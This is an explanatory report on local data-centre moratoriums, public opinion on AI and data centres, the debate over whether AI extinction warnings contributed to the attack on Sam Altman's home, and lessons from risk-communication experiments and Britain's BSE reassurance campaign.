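Local proposals for data centre moratoriums rarely fail. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) lists only three places that had rejected one by August, including Cheyenne, Wyoming, and Gardner, Kansas. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and only one town voted in the industry's favour, according to reports quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

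Counts of local moratoria differ widely. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, found 54 in July. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) counted 632 places that had paused building by September, using software that searches the records of more than 9,000 local governments. The two counts probably use different definitions of a pause, and the company behind the larger one sells that kind of tracking. Even 632 would be only about 7 per cent of the governments it follows.

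Opposition has also disrupted many individual projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of the year. The value for the second quarter, the latest available, was $68 billion. These figures are the announced value of whole projects, many of which will still go ahead. Data Center Watch counted 48 projects blocked or stalled in 2025, while Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) counted 25 cancellations that year.

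Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) attributes delays to shortages of power and grid equipment as well as to opposition. Companies also keep proposing more data centres. The Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals worldwide for sites of more than 100 megawatts in the first half of 2026, which it describes as a historically high level.

### Was New York's pause worth its cost?

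The threshold rule gives a rough answer for New York. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the halted projects at $10 billion. Because a pause only delays this investment, the main cost is the income lost during the wait. If a year's lost income is a tenth of the investment, a one-year pause costs about $1 billion. It would cost New Yorkers more if developers left for good, as the industry's trade association told News 12 (*New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026).

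Suppose the harm to avoid is a rise in household bills like the one on PJM's grid, $10 a month, and that it would last five years. New York has about 7.7 million households, so the loss would be:

7.7 million × $120 a year × 5 years ≈ $4.6 billion

A pause only gives time to write better rules, so Hochul's order was worthwhile if it cut the chance of those higher bills by about 22 percentage points or more. That threshold is $1 billion divided by $4.6 billion.

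By May, data centres had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of demand to New York's grid, more than a third of the state's record demand. But many of those requests will never lead to a connection, and the state could protect households by charging data centres for the upgrades they need. The legislature's bill would have created separate electricity and water rates for them. If officials could have set such rates quickly, the pause added cost for little extra protection. On these numbers, the pause was a defensible precaution, though probably not the cheapest one available.

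Longer bans are harder to justify in this way. Officials can write noise and water rules in a year or two, so they will learn nothing further during most of Independence County's moratorium, which runs through 2031. But the moratorium does little harm unless a developer wants to build there. The county gave its limited water supply as the reason, and if that limit is permanent, a ban may be simpler than a rule.

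### Bargaining or panic

Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reported in October for the news site Semafor that AI companies could soften support for statewide moratoria by committing to pay for related electricity costs and to reduce the effects on the local environment. If people were panicking about data centres, such promises should make little difference to them.

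The sponsor of a poll like this may influence which promises it tests and how it words them. The Rainey Center, a policy organisation looking for effective arguments for data centres, found that 42 per cent of voters became more supportive when they heard that a project would bring grid upgrades. Climate Power's *POLLING MEMO* (2026), from a group that campaigns for clean energy, found that voters backed data centres by a 25-point margin if they ran on clean power. Both sponsors declare their aims openly, and each got a result that suited it. But their aims differ, and both found that many people's opposition depended on the terms.

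Unlike survey respondents considering a hypothetical deal, residents in a real dispute have to decide whether the company will keep its promises. They may have good reasons to doubt it, especially if they know that construction in Saline Township went ahead despite the board's vote. This may help explain why people who seem open to a deal in polls vote for restrictions. A moratorium of six to 18 months is also consistent with bargaining, because it delays construction while officials write the terms.

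Other opponents seem unwilling to negotiate at all. Monterey Park's voters chose a permanent ban, and researchers at the University of Virginia who asked 3,200 adults to name a price for their support concluded that such support would be "costly and scarce". Someone who understands an offer and refuses it isn't panicking either. But Caltech researchers found that some respondents did not realise that a national, state or county ban would keep data centres out of their own county. Their answers are a poor guide to how much support a ban would have if everyone understood it.

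The critics' best evidence is how quickly opinion changed. The 12-point rise that Annenberg measured took about four months, and very few Americans can have started living near a data centre in that time. Most of those who changed their minds must have relied on the news, campaigners or friends, which is how Kuran and Sunstein think an availability cascade spreads. The number of active opposition groups also more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch. But people can also learn from what happened elsewhere, such as changes in another town's bills.

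### Opposition to buildings and fear of AI

Some people may oppose data centres because a planning meeting is the only place where they can object to AI. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the same University of Virginia group, supports this idea. The researchers randomly assigned people to consider a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. People seemed to judge the other three on their own merits, but their opinion of a data centre also reflected their opinion of the AI industry.

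Harvard's analysis of the YouGov survey reached the opposite conclusion, that Americans judge data centres like any other large industrial project. On average they liked data centres better than petrochemical plants and less than car factories or warehouses. Both findings may have been correct at the time. The Harvard survey took place in November 2025, before the most intense disputes, and the Virginia group began its studies in June 2026.

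Annenberg's survey results suggest that fear of AI is not the main cause of opposition to data centres. Opposition to local data centres rose sharply between spring and summer, while expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 per cent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 per cent of the heaviest users. Yet the two groups opposed a local data centre at similar rates, 64 and 60 per cent. If pessimism about AI were the main reason for opposition, that gap should have been much wider than four points.

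Fear of human extinction could explain at most about half of the opposition to new data centres in the October poll by ABC News and its partners. About two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres, while one-third said AI carries a high risk of human extinction. Less extreme worries could explain more, since 57 per cent thought AI was bad for society and 65 per cent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs.

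The same poll suggests that local nuisance can't be the whole explanation, because most Americans oppose new data centres anywhere in the country, including those too far away for them to hear. They may dislike AI, worry about the climate or sympathise with people who live near them.

Researchers could separate these motives by giving all respondents the same description of a building's noise, water use and power demand, but telling half that it will train AI models and the other half that it will store hospital records. Any difference between the two groups' answers would measure opposition to AI itself, and the objections common to both groups would reflect opposition to the building.

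## Whether warnings inflame the public and reassurance calms it

After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, some of AI's supporters blamed people who had warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that "doomers" should look seriously at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. "Doomers" is a mostly hostile name for people who think advanced AI may well destroy humanity.

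Officials dealing with any frightening technology can warn people and risk alarming them, or reassure them and risk being wrong. Researchers have tested the effects of some warnings in experiments. Britain provides a real case of reassurance, because its government reassured the public when mad cow disease appeared.

### The argument over extinction warnings

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, made a fuller case than Krishnan's. She told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. She pointed to an earlier scare in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place. Callers had told police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. The co-founder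 had reportedly suggested that the group abandon nonviolence, and Stop AI says it removed him that year.

Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti tech violence* suggests that apocalyptic warnings might lead to violence because people who think the end is near may accept greater risks and support more extreme acts to prevent it. But it also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans believed they were living in the end times. That would be about 100 million adults, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone because of this belief.

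Groups that campaign on AI safety condemned the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that such violence doesn't work and would be wrong even if it did. Someone can consistently believe that AI may kill everyone and still oppose attacks on the people building it, because a larger danger doesn't make a useless act useful. Mowshowitz also collected posts taunting campaigners that they would bomb data centres if they believed their own warnings. Those posts come closer to encouraging violence than a forecast of extinction does.

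He wanted campaigners to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if they think it is true. He would still let people give estimates of the chance of extinction, or say plainly that building superintelligence would kill everyone, if they believe it. This distinction is sensible because calling a named executive a mass murderer gives an angry listener a particular person to blame, while a forecast describes what a technology may do.

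PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, denied responsibility in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). It also argued that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Mowshowitz thought this kind of argument risked inflaming the situation further. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risks, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it would be wrong to blame the safety community. But he said people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, so campaigners need to work at preventing it.

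Other critics replied that AI executives had been giving the same warnings for years. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that in 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence, told The Guardian that radicalising people against AI doesn't require ideologues, because technology executives already make the case.

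Lozano and Oyekanmi report that hours after the attack, Altman wrote that fear of AI was "justified" and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, found this hollow, partly because OpenAI had lobbied against laws that would have given the public more control over AI. He argued that people who think they can restrain the companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence.

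The executives' warnings don't refute Krishnan, since warnings from campaigners and companies could both have contributed. But they weaken the case for preventing violence by quietening campaigners, because someone who never visited a protest group's website could still learn about the risk of extinction from the head of OpenAI.

### Why the Altman case can't settle it

The suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had little contact with campaign groups. He joined PauseAI's public Discord forum about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI says he held no role, joined no campaigns and attended no events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. Goldman quotes a post from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI says he also joined its forum, introduced himself and asked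 whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after someone told him it would.

The lawyer for the man suspected of attacking the OpenAI CEO's home blames a mental health crisis, and said in May that the man had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" on AI (The Washington Times, 2026). The FBI called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious" (Rodriguez, 2026, *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home …*). Planning doesn't rule out psychosis, because people with delusions can prepare carefully.

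These facts fit several explanations. Warnings may have frightened a man who would otherwise have stayed at home. He may have been frightened already and gone looking for people who agreed with him. Or an illness may have made him violent, and he may have fixed on AI because it was in the news, in which case he might have attacked someone else in a world without AI. If Stop AI's account is accurate, he was already thinking about violence when he arrived at its forum, so he probably didn't get the idea there. He could still have got his fear of extinction from PauseAI, from Altman or from a film. No trial can establish which explanation is right, because that depends on what he would have done if he had never heard the warnings.

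Many people think AI is likely to cause human extinction but do not act on that belief. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27 per cent held this belief but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. The United States has roughly 170 million registered voters, so about 46 million would hold the belief, and one of the recent attacks clearly seems to have come from it.

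The figure also shows how hard it would be to rule out that the warnings contribute to attacks. If they raised each believer's chance of committing an attack by one in 46 million a year, they would cause one extra attack a year on average. No survey could detect a change that small. So the warnings could have contributed to a serious crime even if they were harmless for nearly everyone who heard them.

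Even if warnings sometimes lead to violence, that alone isn't a reason to stop giving them. Reports that a factory is poisoning a river may inspire someone to attack the factory's manager, but the neighbours still need to know about the poison. An accurate warning can prevent enough harm to outweigh a small added risk of violence, while an exaggerated one adds the same risk and gives people worse information.

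### Experiments on warnings about AI

Another complaint about extinction warnings is that they distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five news items about AI's threat to human survival, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and serious those outcomes were.

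Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would have risen about as much if a quarter of the readers had moved up one point and the rest had not moved. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, ratings of how serious those harms would be dropped by 0.42 points out of ten, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than a catastrophe.

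This is good evidence that the headlines don't distract individual readers from present harms, at least just after they have read a few. It doesn't show what happens after years of such coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as if it were human, adds that the experiments don't settle whether talk of extinction draws funding and regulators' attention away from present harms. A minister with one AI bill to write may have to choose between problems, even if voters can worry about both.

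Many Americans already agree that the risk of extinction from AI deserves attention. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 voters surveyed in July 2023 agreed with the statement on extinction that Altman and other executives had signed that year. In a 2024 survey, about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it. The two groups are too different to show whether opinion changed between the surveys.

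Campaigners may not need to frighten people to win support for rules. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the political message-testing firm Engagious, found that respondents backed six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". The firm admitted that its first attempt to argue for worrying about catastrophic risks had fallen short. Support might be weaker if opponents also described what the rules would cost, but these results give little reason to exaggerate the danger to get a law passed.

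None of this evidence measures violence. Hoes and Gilardi recorded 19 outcomes, including support for a petition but not approval of attacks. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether AI warnings increase that approval. Researchers could randomly give some people a warning alone and others the same warning with a lawful way to respond, then compare what each group considers justified.

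They would have to word the questions carefully. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from a research institute at Ohio State University, mentions a poll in which 24 per cent of Americans said that violence is sometimes justified. When the institute's own study used AI to ask people follow-up questions, far fewer turned out to endorse political violence. Some people who choose "sometimes" may be thinking of self-defence or a revolution against a dictator. Even a well-worded experiment would measure only approval of violence, not violence itself.

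### Precautions that worry people

Governments sometimes take small precautions to calm the public by making people feel better protected. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether this works for radio waves from mobile phones and masts. In October 2003 they gave 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck, in Austria, a short text stating that existing exposure limits protected the public adequately. Some versions also described one of three precautions: advice to keep exposure as low as possible, a demand to keep masts away from places such as schools, or Switzerland's decision to tighten its limits tenfold.

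People who read about a precaution felt more threatened than people who read only that the limits were adequate. The difference was clear for the Swiss limits and for keeping masts away from schools, and borderline for the general advice. In a second experiment with 84 people, the precaution was involving residents in choosing mast sites. Reading about this did not significantly change how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust that the authorities were protecting public health.

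The readers' reaction was quite reasonable. If a government says that the limits are safe and then tightens them, a reader may well suspect that it knows something it hasn't said. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, recognised that such messages can seem inconsistent and arouse suspicion. Making people feel slightly more threatened is also acceptable if the precaution is worth taking. The experiments do, however, undermine the idea of taking a precaution only to soothe people.

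Later experiments mostly had similar results. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, a 2018 review of them, describes one important exception, in which people became more worried after reading any brochure about the fields, even a purely technical one. Part of the effect may therefore come from simply raising the subject.

Wiedemann and Schütz also added a sentence to half of the texts saying that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether the protection was sufficient. This made no detectable difference to fear or trust, though with about 120 people in each half of the larger experiment, they could easily have missed a small effect. Larger experiments on other subjects had similar results. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues found that giving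 a numerical range around a figure, such as an unemployment total, reduced trust in it only slightly. A vague statement that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

### Films that make people feel ill

A warning can also produce symptoms. In an experiment by Witthöft and Rubin, published in 2013, 147 people watched either a television documentary about the possible dangers of wifi or an unrelated film. The researchers then pretended to expose them to a wifi signal. According to EMF-Portal, a database of research on electromagnetic fields, 82 people blamed symptoms on the fake signal. Those who had watched the documentary reported more and stronger symptoms, especially if they were already anxious, and people who blamed the signal became more likely to think they were sensitive to such fields.

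Doctors call this a nocebo effect, in which expecting harm gives someone real symptoms even though the supposed cause isn't real. More than half of the participants reported symptoms, but only about half of the participants could have seen the alarming film, so much of the effect probably came from believing that a signal was on.

A more recent experiment supports that reading. Verrender, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *What is the effect of alarmist media …?*, showed 144 people 15 minutes of either a film about the dangers of wireless technology or an interview with two astrophysicists. They then openly switched on a real phone-like signal for some participants and left it off for others. A meter beeped and flashed when the signal was on. People who knew it was on reported more symptoms. The alarming film made no detectable difference, and neither the film nor the signal raised cortisol,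 a stress hormone.

The same research group had found an effect of alarming films in an earlier study, so the evidence is mixed. Such films may have less effect now that nearly everyone has lived with wifi for years. At most, these results show that a frightening report can make some people feel ill for a while. They don't show that it makes anyone burn down a mast, and they concern a signal that wasn't hurting anybody. A film that persuaded people to leave a house full of carbon monoxide would be worth showing even if it made a few of them imagine headaches.

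### The British government and mad cow disease

BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread among British cattle through feed containing the remains of infected animals. Vets identified it in 1986. For the next ten years, ministers and their advisers told the public that beef was safe.

| Date | Who | Message |
|---|---|---|
| February 1989 | The government's expert working party | The risk to people appears remote, but the consequences would be extremely serious if this is wrong |
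| May 1990 | John Gummer, agriculture minister | Beef is safe; he offers his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras |
| May 1990 | Sir Donald Acheson, chief medical officer | Everyone can safely eat British beef, including children |
| December 1995 | John Major, prime minister | There is no scientific evidence that people can catch BSE |
| 20 March 1996 | Stephen Dorrell, health secretary | Ten people under 42 have a new form of a fatal brain disease, and the most likely cause is BSE |

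Gummer had a reason to act in May 1990. A pet cat had died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE could pass to other species, and some schools had stopped serving beef. The government had also taken precautions, banning the suspect feed in 1988 and banning cattle brains, spinal cords and other high-risk parts from human food in 1989.

Major's statement was accurate but reassured people more than it should have. Brain diseases of this kind can take ten years or more to appear. If people had caught BSE in the late 1980s, few would have been ill by 1995, so a lack of human cases was weak evidence of safety. The working party's warning that its assessment might be wrong was more useful, but ministers had largely stopped mentioning it.

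Dorrell's announcement caused the collapse that his colleagues had been trying to prevent. Beef sales in Britain fell by about 40 per cent at first, and McDonald's stopped using British beef within days. A week after the announcement, the European Union banned exports of British beef worldwide. The government paid farmers to destroy millions of older cattle, and the crisis eventually cost taxpayers several billion pounds.

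An official inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk was remote. They were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, and the inquiry concluded that their "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". When the news changed in 1996, the public felt betrayed.

Reassurance also weakened the precautions, which helped make beef less safe. The inquiry found that officials had failed to explain the possible danger to the people who had to carry out and enforce the rules. A slaughterhouse worker who has heard that beef is perfectly safe has little reason to remove a spinal cord carefully. Acheson's assurance depended on slaughterhouses removing such parts properly, but in 1995 inspectors found carcasses with pieces of cord still attached.

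The government was closer to the truth about the size of the risk than its reputation suggests. The new disease, variant CJD, has killed 178 people in Britain, or about one in 320,000 of the population at the time. In the years after 1996, some scientists feared that it might kill hundreds of thousands. Someone who gave up beef in 1990 avoided a very small danger, but nobody could have known how small it was, and eating chicken instead was hardly a sacrifice. Ministers were wrong to express far more certainty than they had.

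BSE became famous because the reassurance failed. Nobody holds an inquiry into the many official assurances that turn out to be right, so this one case can't show how often reassurance backfires, though it does show how much harm a failure can do. Two years later, when British parents began to worry about the MMR vaccine, officials correctly told them it was safe, and many didn't believe it. Memories of BSE may have contributed, though nobody can say how much.

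### What a careful warning would contain

A careful warning would give a probability and state the period and the people it covers. "Remote" could mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another. Where nobody can calculate a figure, as with BSE in 1990 or human extinction from AI, experts can still give their best judgement and say that it is one. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. That figure is frightening enough that a warning need not present such an outcome as certain.

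It would also describe the uncertainty, including how far experts disagree and what evidence would change their minds. A single median doesn't show that some AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe near zero and others think it is the most likely outcome. Officials who admit uncertainty from the start can change their advice later without seeming to have deceived anyone. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the governor said one day that there was no cause for alarm and the next day advised pregnant women to leave.

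People also need to know what the authorities are doing about the danger and why. The Innsbruck experiments suggest that even a sensible precaution can worry people if it seems to contradict an earlier assurance. In May 1990 Gummer could have said that BSE probably couldn't infect people, but that scientists weren't sure and many people might die if it could. He could have added that the government had therefore banned the riskiest parts of the animal, that the ban would work only if slaughterhouses followed it, and that the government would publish inspection results. Some people would have stopped eating beef, but some stopped anyway, and slaughterhouse workers would have known why their work mattered.

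Finally, a warning should offer something lawful and useful to do. Anyone worried about BSE could eat something else. No one can avoid the risk of extinction from AI on their own, so the options are political, such as supporting a law, joining a peaceful campaign or giving evidence to a body like the citizens' board in Cambridge. Offering people these options could plausibly prevent violence, but this is untested. Goldman reports that Lubrano advises engaging with AI's critics, because ignoring them can breed resentment and, in a few people, something worse. But inviting people to take part will do little good if the decision has already been made.
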